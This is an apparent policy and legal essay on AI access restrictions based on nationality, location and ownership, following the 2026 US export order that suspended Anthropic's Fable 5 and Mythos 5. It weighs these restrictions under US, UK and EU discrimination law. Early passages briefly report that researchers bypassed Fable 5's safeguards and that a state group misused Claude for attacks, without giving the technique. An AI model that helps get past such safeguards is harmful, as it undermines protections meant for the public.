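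The order to Anthropic took effect immediately. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

Anthropic objected that the bypass revealed nothing special. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)).

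The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

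On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, whom the administration had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that the government had asked for this limit and that the company did not want it to become the default.

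The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed, according to Quartz (2026).

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. This burden falls on programmers of every nationality, and none of them has to prove their citizenship.

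### Why a nationality rule means checking every user

To block foreigners, a company has to tell them apart from citizens. An internet address may show where a user is, and a payment card shows at most where she banks, but neither shows her citizenship. If 93 of every 100 users in the United States are citizens, the company must check all 100 to find the 7 it has to refuse. Otherwise it can shut off everyone, as Anthropic did, or guess from names and languages, which would sort citizens by ethnicity.

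The check would also have to be stricter than Claude's present one. Most American driving licences don't show citizenship, so many users would need a passport. If a passport were the only accepted proof, the Californian survey by Rothschild and colleagues implies that 47% of Black citizens and 81% of white citizens would pass, a ratio of 0.58. A rule aimed at foreigners would then shut out most Black citizens in the state. Accepting a birth certificate together with a photo ID would reduce the gap, but users would have to find a second document and the company would have to verify it.

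Immigration status complicates the check further, because US export regulations ordinarily treat permanent residents and recognised refugees like citizens. A company that checked only passports would wrongly refuse these people. To admit them, it would need their immigration papers.

Employers would have to ask similar questions. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. A hospital that had never recorded its staff's nationalities might have to find them out before letting staff use a chatbot.

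Lutnick's exemption avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. In effect, it made access depend on a person's employer rather than their nationality. From 26 June, a French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, while an American engineer at an unlisted company could not.

Better identity checks would make a future nationality rule easier to enforce. A company that already had every user's passport on file could cut off foreigners within minutes without cutting off citizens. Many people would keep their access, but such orders might also become more common, because voters and American businesses would no longer lose access themselves.

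### How the government chose approved partners

The administration has not published the criteria for approval. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that a model would end up with someone else, and that suitable safeguards were in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He listed the approved organisations in an annex and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. They include major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). OpenAI did not name its roughly 20 customers at the time.

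Foreign partners had to wait longer than American ones. Early in June, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. At the end of the month, it had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still negotiating over the rest. Semafor also reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Business ties to China therefore seem to count against an applicant, but nobody outside the process knows how much.

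In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to grant licences or restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. An assessor would need the same information, and a list of the organisations that applied and failed, to calculate a pass rate for small firms, universities or foreign-owned companies.

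The June controls have ended, but the government still influences access. A 2 June executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the arrangement as de facto licensing.

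The framework is secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies that were eager to join the programme but unsure how. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Large companies can hire lobbyists to find out what the government wants, but small ones may never learn that they could have applied.

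### Who bears a block within a country

A location block applies to everyone in a country, but people with a foreign bank card, a foreign employer or relatives abroad have more ways to get around it. Students, people on low incomes and people who work for local firms are therefore the most likely to stay shut out.

Evasion affects both the fairness and the safety of a country block, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 ordinary people in a blocked country want to use an AI tool. Of the 100 with foreign connections, 60 get in, compared with 45 of the other 900. The pass rates are 60% and 5%, whereas a block that nobody could evade would have refused both groups equally. Suppose also that ten intelligence officers want the tool, and that nine get in because evading such blocks is part of their job. The block then stops one officer and 895 ordinary people.

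Real cases suggest that determined attackers get past country blocks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an attack on about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

Blocks probably work better against companies. A business that wants thousands of seats needs a contract and an invoice in its own name, so it can't easily evade a rule about ownership. A block also gives the AI company grounds to close an account as soon as it learns where the user is, without having to prove misuse.

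Refugees and political opponents have a particular complaint, because a block can treat them as agents of the government they oppose. A location block stops affecting them once they reach a permitted country, but a nationality block still applies. Some of the Russians abroad who told Meduza that Claude had banned them after they uploaded their passports were in this position. A critic who still lives in the country loses a foreign tool for research or translation, while state agencies may have good domestic models and staff to run them.

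A student in Shanghai can use strong Chinese models, some of them free, but these may be a poor substitute if the student wants to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors.

### What studies of blocked countries found

The best evidence on sudden national bans comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and its lack of an age check, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools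 for bypassing internet blocks.

The recovery may therefore have happened because programmers regained access, not because they could manage without it. If so, the main harm was the disruption, which lasted longest for those who couldn't regain access.

A second paper by the same researchers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), complicates this. It tracks the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. So a block may not always hurt the least skilled most. But both papers measure the effects of a few weeks without a 2023 chatbot. Today's AI agents can do whole programming jobs, so losing them would probably do more harm.

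Evidence on longer blocks comes from scientists' use of ChatGPT. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched the abstracts of papers posted online for words that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve". They estimated that researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of these papers by August 2023, and that its use was more common in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, such as China and Russia. The difference appeared before China's own chatbots became widely available.

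Higher use in blocked countries does not alone show that the block had no effect. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with English, so without the block they might have used ChatGPT even more. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in the blocked ones. But their method detects polished prose, and a co-author abroad could have done the polishing. Scientists who publish in English also have more foreign contacts than most of their compatriots. The study is good evidence that well-connected people can still benefit from blocked tools, but it provides little evidence about people like a schoolteacher in a provincial town.

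### The security case and its critics

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The fear had some basis, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Its critics pointed out that a company that advertises its product as dangerous should expect a government to believe it. Officials who hear that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards may also lack time to work out which users are a threat, and a temporary stop limits the damage while they investigate.

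This is a reasonable argument for suspending a model, but a weaker one for suspending it by nationality. If the bypass made Fable 5 dangerous, an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered citizens of Britain and Canada, which share intelligence with the United States. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the regulation behind it concerns particular countries. The order probably used nationality because export controls give the Commerce Department power over what reaches foreigners, but not over ordinary sales to Americans.

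Nationality may still be a risk factor. Suppose 1 in 100,000 foreign users works for a hostile intelligence service, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 citizens. A foreigner is then ten times as likely to be a spy, but a rule that refuses all foreigners shuts out 99,999 harmless people for each spy. Anyone who defends the rule has to argue that one spy could do enough harm to justify this, and that the rule would stop the spy.

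Other critics worried more about the consequences for the United States. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting access departs from the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, 2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* urges the government to work with allies instead of surprising them. At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. Granados Hernández objects in *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* that Washington could withdraw this privilege at any time.

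The RUSI commentary accepts that there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than other people. Its concern is accountability, including who sets the tiers, by which published criteria, and what people can do if they are placed in the wrong one. It contrasts the American framework, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, whose text anyone can read. It also expects poorer countries to turn to Chinese open models, which they can download and keep. A block meant to preserve American security would then push users toward models the United States does not control.

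### Graded vetting of foreign staff

The order was especially awkward for AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at the main AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China.

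Export law has long restricted foreign staff. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Aircraft and chip makers therefore use technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see what. The article proposes the same for AI companies, with vetting that depends on what an employee can access.

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
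|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking abilities | Review of contacts with countries of concern |
| Copy the model's weights or disable its safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review of finances and foreign ties, continued monitoring |

The review of contacts follows an American rule on arms exports that does not bar people from military technology because of their nationality alone. The employer looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business ties and other signs of risk. Under this system, an engineer who was born in China and left at age five would get a different decision on access from a colleague who advises a Chinese ministry.

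This is clearly better than a blanket ban, but it would still burden some groups more than others. Someone who visits her parents in Chengdu every year has regular travel and continuing contacts, and immigrants are much more likely than other people to have family in such a country. Chinese nationals would face extra obstacles even after good results. They have no equivalent of the licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries, so some would need an individual licence and couldn't do the controlled work while they waited. The government's policy is to refuse them licences for technology under the arms rules.

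The proposal would also harm people whom vetting misjudges. California gives job applicants the right to see certain background reports about them. The article suggests that Congress override such rules for sensitive AI jobs to keep counterintelligence findings secret. An applicant whom investigators confused with someone else could then lose the job with no chance to point out the mistake.

Graded vetting works better for a few thousand employees than for hundreds of millions of customers, because nobody could review every chatbot user's foreign contacts. But the principle of matching the check to what a person can do with the tool applies to both groups. Under that principle, everyone could use Fable 5 for ordinary purposes, and only people who want Mythos 5 would be asked about foreign ties.

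### Why a nationality rule is closer to disparate treatment

With a document check, the gap between groups comes from something other than the trait itself, such as who owns a passport, and it would disappear if everyone had one. A nationality rule is meant to separate citizens from foreigners, so the more accurate the check becomes, the closer the pass rates get to 100% for citizens and 0% for foreigners. The rule is therefore disparate treatment in the sense used here, even if the officials who wrote it felt no hostility toward foreigners, though it is not necessarily unlawful.

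The other two blocks are harder to classify. A location rule applies regardless of citizenship, so a Canadian in Shanghai is refused like everyone else there, but most of the people it excludes share a nationality and often an ethnicity. An ownership rule applies to companies, and its effect on individuals depends on where they work. Both are closer to disparate impact, unless the AI provider chose the rule to exclude people of a particular nationality.

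Comparing pass rates reveals little about a nationality rule, since the result is known in advance. An assessor learns more by asking why the rule covers each nationality on its list, whether a person can overcome the presumption with evidence about herself, and how long the rule will last. The June order covered every nationality but one, let individuals clear themselves only through a licence that Anthropic had to request, and had no end date.

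## Where discrimination law reaches these restrictions

Whether a disparate impact or disparate treatment is illegal depends on the setting and the trait involved. Most American discrimination laws concern employers, landlords, lenders or bodies that receive federal money, and an AI company turning away a customer is usually none of these. British and EU laws cover services in general, so a refusal that is legal in Texas can be illegal in Britain.

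### *Griggs* and the three-step test

Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina where, until 1965, Black employees could work only in the lowest-paid department. When Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect that year, the company began to require new applicants for the higher-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests, including one of general ability. Applicants also needed a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees hired before these requirements existed were doing the same jobs well.

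In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Nobody had shown that the tests or the diploma measured the ability to do the jobs, and the Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that excluded Black workers without such a connection. Title VII did not mention disparate impact at the time. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, recount that the Court weakened the doctrine in 1989 and that Congress responded in 1991 by writing it into the statute. The test now has three steps:

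1. **Disparity.** The person challenging a practice shows that it burdens a protected group disproportionately.
2. **Justification.** The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The order matters because each side loses if it lacks evidence at its own step. A user refused by an AI company would have trouble at the first step, since only the company knows how many people it refused.

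The Constitution sets a different standard, which requires a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone did not make the test unconstitutional. It feared that a rule based only on effects would put many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws in doubt, because they burden poor people more than rich ones. The Constitution restrains only governments, so it applies here only when a government orders or runs the check.

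### Which US laws protect a refused customer

| Law | Does it cover a customer refused an AI tool? | Must the claimant prove intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Title II of the Civil Rights Act (public accommodations) | Doubtful for an online service | Unsettled |
| Section 1981 (contracts) | Yes, for race | Yes |
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Only if the provider receives federal funding | Yes |
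| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Only if the customer is applying for credit | Yes under the current rule, which is in litigation |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Depends on the court | No |
| California's Unruh Act | Yes | Yes, except for some disability claims |
| New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination | Probably | No |

**Public accommodations.** Title II forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that online chat rooms were not such places. Even for physical places, it is unclear whether disparate impact is enough to violate Title II. In *Hardie v. NCAA* (2017), Dominic Hardie challenged a rule, meant to protect people, that barred anyone with a felony conviction from coaching at youth tournaments certified by the governing body of American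 college sports. He argued that the rule disproportionately excluded Black coaches. The appeals court assumed that Title II allowed this argument but ruled against him because he had not shown that a less discriminatory rule would work as well.

Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts as white citizens. An AI subscription is a contract, so the law covers it. But the claimant has to prove that the company discriminated intentionally and that she would have got the contract if her race had been different. A company that asked only users with Arab names for a passport would probably break this law, while one that asked everybody would not.

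Title VI covers programmes that receive federal financial assistance. A university that offers students an AI tool is more likely to qualify than the company that makes it, because selling software to the government ordinarily doesn't count as receiving assistance. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving-licence exam, the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue under Title VI over disparate impact, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

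A subscription paid in advance involves no credit. If a business asks to pay for its AI use later, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act might apply, but only to the decision about payment terms.

**Disability.** The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids businesses to use eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary, whether or not the business meant to exclude anyone. Businesses can set safety requirements but must base them on actual risks, not speculation. In a Justice Department example close to an AI identity check, a shop that accepts only a driving licence as identification for a cheque breaks the law if some customers cannot get one because of a disability and another photo ID would do. The main obstacle to applying the act to AI tools is that courts disagree about whether it covers businesses without physical premises. The federal appeals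 court for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires a connection to a physical place.

California's Unruh Act covers all business establishments and protects citizenship and immigration status as well as race. In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's supreme court held that someone who visits a website intending to use its services, but leaves because its terms exclude them, can sue without signing up. But the act generally requires intentional discrimination, unless the conduct also violates the Americans with Disabilities Act.

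Employment law can also reach an AI restriction indirectly. Suppose an employer requires all its programmers to use an AI agent that has a passport check, and dismisses those who fail it. The AI company is not their employer, but if the requirement disproportionately excluded one ethnic group, the employer would have to justify it under Title VII.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to amend their Title VI rules, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law*, which supports the change. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, then stopped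 investigating complaints based only on disparate impact.

The Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025 (Department of Justice, 2025), without asking for public comment, according to Harvard EELP, which tracks federal regulation. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)) and the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). The health department's change took effect on 24 July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Since *Sandoval* had already ruled out private disparate-impact lawsuits under Title VI, a student whose federally funded university uses an unfair check now has little prospect of a Title VI claim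 without evidence of intentional discrimination.

Credit law changed in a similar way. A rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in April limits discrimination claims against lenders to cases with evidence of intentional bias, such as emails (Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*). The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and three other organisations sued. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it has applied since 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

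The Federal Trade Commission's change is the most relevant to AI customers because the commission polices unfair practices toward consumers in general. In August 2026, it abandoned discrimination cases based on disparate impact. It said such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

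These changes affect enforcement more than they affect the statutes. In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that Congress had acquiesced in *Griggs*, but it would limit liability to practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues point out that the opinion does not bind courts and cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 law. Employees can still sue under Title VII. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims in housing also stands, although the federal housing department has proposed dropping its own rule on them (HUD, 2026). As of late 2026, private plaintiffs and the states therefore do most of the enforcing. None of this gives customers who are refused access to an AI tool a new federal claim.

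### The states that moved the other way

Allen and Timko, who write for employers, list California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois as states that have recently strengthened protection against disparate impact. Most of these changes concern jobs. New York's December 2025 law, for example, bars employment practices that unintentionally discriminate (Bloomberg Law, *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law*, 2025). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026), but AI subscriptions don't fall into any of these categories.

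The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) go further, applying the three-step test to public accommodations and contracting as well as jobs. At the second step, a business must show that its practice is necessary for a core interest and effectively serves it. The state says the rules clarify existing law and create no new liability.

Several details suit AI restrictions well:

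- A claimant can challenge a rule that the company has announced but not yet applied, if evidence shows that it will burden a group disproportionately.
- Survey and census data can count as evidence. A claimant could use figures on passport ownership without having the company's records, but guesses and anecdotes alone are not enough.
- A company that relies on an outside vendor must take reasonable steps to make sure the vendor's system complies. OpenAI and Anthropic could not simply blame Persona for a biased check.
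- Protected traits include nationality, age and disability as well as race.

The main uncertainty is whether an AI service is a "place of public accommodation". New Jersey's supreme court held in *Dale v. Boy Scouts of America* (1999) that a place need not have a fixed location, which supports covering online services. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2000 on free-association grounds. New Jersey law also forbids discriminatory refusals to contract, so the company might be liable even if a chatbot is not a place of public accommodation. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI tool.

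These state protections may not last. The executive order required the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides them. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* suggests that employers might also use the Justice Department's constitutional argument against state laws, but that courts in the more protective states would probably not be receptive.

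### Why the law fits AI decisions poorly

Banks and colleagues argue that American discrimination law is especially hard to apply when software makes the decision. A lender's model might never receive data on race but learn that people who shop at certain stores repay less often. If those stores have mostly Black customers, the model can produce a racial disparity that nobody intended, without classifying anyone by race in the Supreme Court's formal sense. Disparate impact is the main legal doctrine that could apply, but it also has problems here.

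Courts developed disparate impact doctrine to remove barriers that were both unfair and inaccurate, like Duke Power's diploma requirement. If groups really differ in what a model predicts, making the model more accurate can increase the disparity, and its owner will then offer accuracy as the justification. At the third step of the analysis, where a plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory alternative, an alternative that reduces one disparity may increase another. For example, an age check with equal false-refusal rates across groups can have unequal predictive value, and the law provides little guidance on which disparity matters more.

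Software can also burden groups that no law protects. If ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes adults who share an account with a child for minors, those adults have no discrimination claim as a group unless they can show that most of them also belong to a protected group, such as an ethnic minority.

The argument applies best to age prediction, face software and automated risk ratings. A passport requirement is an ordinary written rule, and the three-step test suits it about as well as it suited Duke Power's diploma requirement. The problem with applying American law to a passport requirement is whom the law covers.

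### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

The Equality Act 2010 applies in Great Britain to anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free. A rule that a company applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, the claimant suffers that disadvantage, and the company cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

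In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant does not have to explain why the disadvantage arises. Ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling would help someone challenging software that analyzes faces and makes errors its developer cannot explain.

Proportionality has roughly four parts. The aim must be important enough, the rule must actually serve it, no less burdensome rule would serve it equally well, and the benefit must outweigh the burden on the disadvantaged group. The first three resemble the later steps of the American test, but the fourth has no clear counterpart. A company that proves its check is necessary, and has no workable alternative, would normally win under the American test, but a British court could still find that the burden on one group outweighs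 the benefit.

The act does not protect under-18s from age discrimination in services, so a sixteen-year-old barred from Claude has no age claim. A twenty-year-old whom the software wrongly classifies as a minor might have one, although the company could argue that its age check is proportionate. For disabled people, the act also requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments and to plan those adjustments in advance.

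The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to forbid direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in goods and services. A rule with a disparate impact must have a legitimate aim, and its means must be appropriate and necessary. In services, protection against discrimination based on age, religion or disability depends more on national law.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how the directive treats security measures. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma district, instead of the usual 1.7 metres, to prevent tampering. Residents could not read them. The court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but said the practice would be unlawful if other measures could achieve those aims or if its burden on residents was disproportionate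 to its benefit.

*Jyske Finans* (2017) concerned a rule closer to a know-your-customer check. A Danish lender asked for additional identification from customers whose driving licences showed a birthplace outside the EU and a few associated countries. A Danish citizen born in Bosnia complained. The court found no ethnic discrimination, direct or indirect, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnicity and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group. A claimant challenging an AI company's check therefore has to show that it burdens a particular ethnic group, not just foreign-born people in general.

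### Nationality and geo-blocking

Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. An AI company that refused all Chinese citizens in Leeds would be discriminating directly, and companies generally cannot defend direct race discrimination as proportionate. The act makes exceptions for some acts that the law requires and for proportionate action to safeguard national security, but to use the security exception the company would need evidence of a real risk. A block on people living in China applies regardless of citizenship, and the act probably would not cover a Chinese citizen there anyway.

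The Race Equality Directive expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, but the EU's regulation against unjustified geo-blocking, in force since December 2018, covers some of them. Companies that sell electronic services in the EU, including foreign companies, may not refuse a customer there because of nationality, place of residence or place of establishment. An exception for services that mainly provide copyrighted works, such as films, probably would not cover a chatbot. A provider that served Germany but not Bulgaria would have a problem under the regulation, and it seems that a provider that closed the accounts of Russian citizens living in Latvia would too.

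The EU regulation does not help a student in Shanghai. It probably does not help a Chinese-owned business in Berlin either, because that business is established in Germany and the regulation does not cover discrimination based on ownership. It allows a refusal that EU law or a member state's law requires, but not one that only American law requires. If Anthropic had obeyed the June 2026 export order by cutting off only foreigners, it might have broken the regulation.

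In the United States, a nationality rule may violate California's Unruh Act or New Jersey law, unless federal law requires it. Courts disagree about whether Section 1981 forbids private companies to discriminate against noncitizens. If the government imposes the rule, courts usually give the government wide discretion over foreigners, especially when it cites national security.

### One passport check under three legal systems

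Suppose a private AI company sells prepaid subscriptions in the United States, Britain and the EU, and accepts only a passport as identification. It refuses 20% of people from one ethnic group and 5% of everyone else. Nobody at the company intended this difference. The pass rates of 80% and 95% would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but people in the group are four times as likely to be refused. The claimant belongs to the group and has a valid driving licence but no passport.

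| Law | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Fails | The company is private, and there is no discriminatory purpose |
| Title II | Probably fails | An online service may not be a "place", and disparate impact may not count |
| Section 1981 | Fails | No intent |
| Title VI | Fails | No federal funding and no private claim for disparate impact |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fails | No credit |
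| Americans with Disabilities Act | Fails | The claim concerns ethnicity |
| California's Unruh Act | Fails | No intent |
| New Jersey law | May succeed | Disparate impact counts, if the law covers the service |
| UK Equality Act | Probably succeeds | It covers services, and a driving licence is an obvious alternative |
| EU directive, through national law | Probably succeeds | It covers services, and a national identity card is an obvious alternative |

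In New Jersey, the claimant could use survey data on passport ownership to show the disparity. The company might answer that it needs passports to stop banned users from returning under false names, and it would have to show that checking passports does this. She could then point out that Anthropic accepts driving licences for the same purpose. The company's best reply is that modern passports contain a chip that software can verify, while most licences do not. If the company proved that accepting licences would let many more banned users return, her claim would probably fail.

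Given the same evidence, the court in the British case would still have to decide whether keeping out those banned users justified refusing a fifth of an ethnic group. If the claimant won, the court would have to consider other remedies before awarding damages, because the company had not meant to discriminate. In the EU, the argument about chips is weaker, since newer national identity cards have them too.

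The Section 1981 claim could succeed if there were evidence of intent, such as emails showing that the company had kept the passport rule because it wanted fewer customers from that group. The rule would then be disparate treatment. The disparity would also help prove intent, but it would rarely be enough alone.

### Whether liability is fair to the company

Critics of disparate-impact liability argue that it blames companies for inequalities they did not create. The AI company in the example did not decide who gets a passport, and it may not know its customers' ethnicity. It could still be sued over a check it applied honestly to everyone. A small developer might respond by dropping a useful check or not offering the tool at all.

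A second criticism is that the law pushes companies toward discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who sued New Haven after the city discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones. Justice Scalia added that disparate-impact rules place "a racial thumb on the scales". Banks and colleagues, who defend the doctrine, think the Court may move further in his direction. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court narrowed the main American voting rights law, and weeks later it referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution".

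The Justice Department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) argues for a test that is easier on employers. An employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The challenger would have to prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and that an alternative would be equally effective. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) objects that these changes would make discrimination harder to prove.

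Supporters of liability reply that a company can keep a check it needs if nobody can identify a workable alternative. Without liability, a company has little reason to look for an alternative, because the harm falls on the customers it refuses. The test can also expose hidden prejudice, which people rarely put in writing.

For identity documents, the supporters have the better argument. The company did not cause the gap in passport ownership, but it chose to accept only passports. It can fix the problem by accepting licences from everyone, without asking about race or treating anyone differently. Scalia's objection is stronger against a company that sets different face-matching thresholds for different races, because that company would be sorting customers by race. It could avoid that by using better software or offering everyone an alternative to face matching.

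## How to weigh the protection against the unequal burden

A restriction can be legal and still ask too much of the people it shuts out. The moral argument against such a restriction has four premises:

1. It burdens an already disadvantaged group more than other people.
2. Members of that group are no more likely to misuse the tool.
3. The burden is serious.
4. Another rule would protect about as well and burden the group less.

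So the restriction is wrong if it is wrong to impose a serious, unequal burden on harmless people for almost no extra safety. Few people would deny this principle, so a defender of the restriction has to reject one of the premises.

### Testing the premises

A gap in refusal rates shows that a group loses access more often, but not that it is disadvantaged overall. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a language test that keeps many immigrants out of humanities faculties. They study law, medicine or engineering instead and end up with better lives than everyone else. The test disadvantages them in one respect, but he sees no injustice to them overall. Anthropic's ownership rule may also burden engineers at Chinese-owned companies who are richer than most of the people it admits. Averages can also hide who loses within a group. A rule that requires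 a passport may hardly affect a group's richer members, who travel, but exclude many of its poorer ones.

An identity check refuses people because they lack a document, so a difference in danger between ethnic groups would not justify it. Its defenders need to show that people without the document are more dangerous than people with it. Even then, if misuse is rare, nearly everyone the check refuses is harmless. Apparent differences in danger may also be false. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives the example of arrest records, which overstate crime among the people police watch most closely. An AI company's ban records could have the same flaw.

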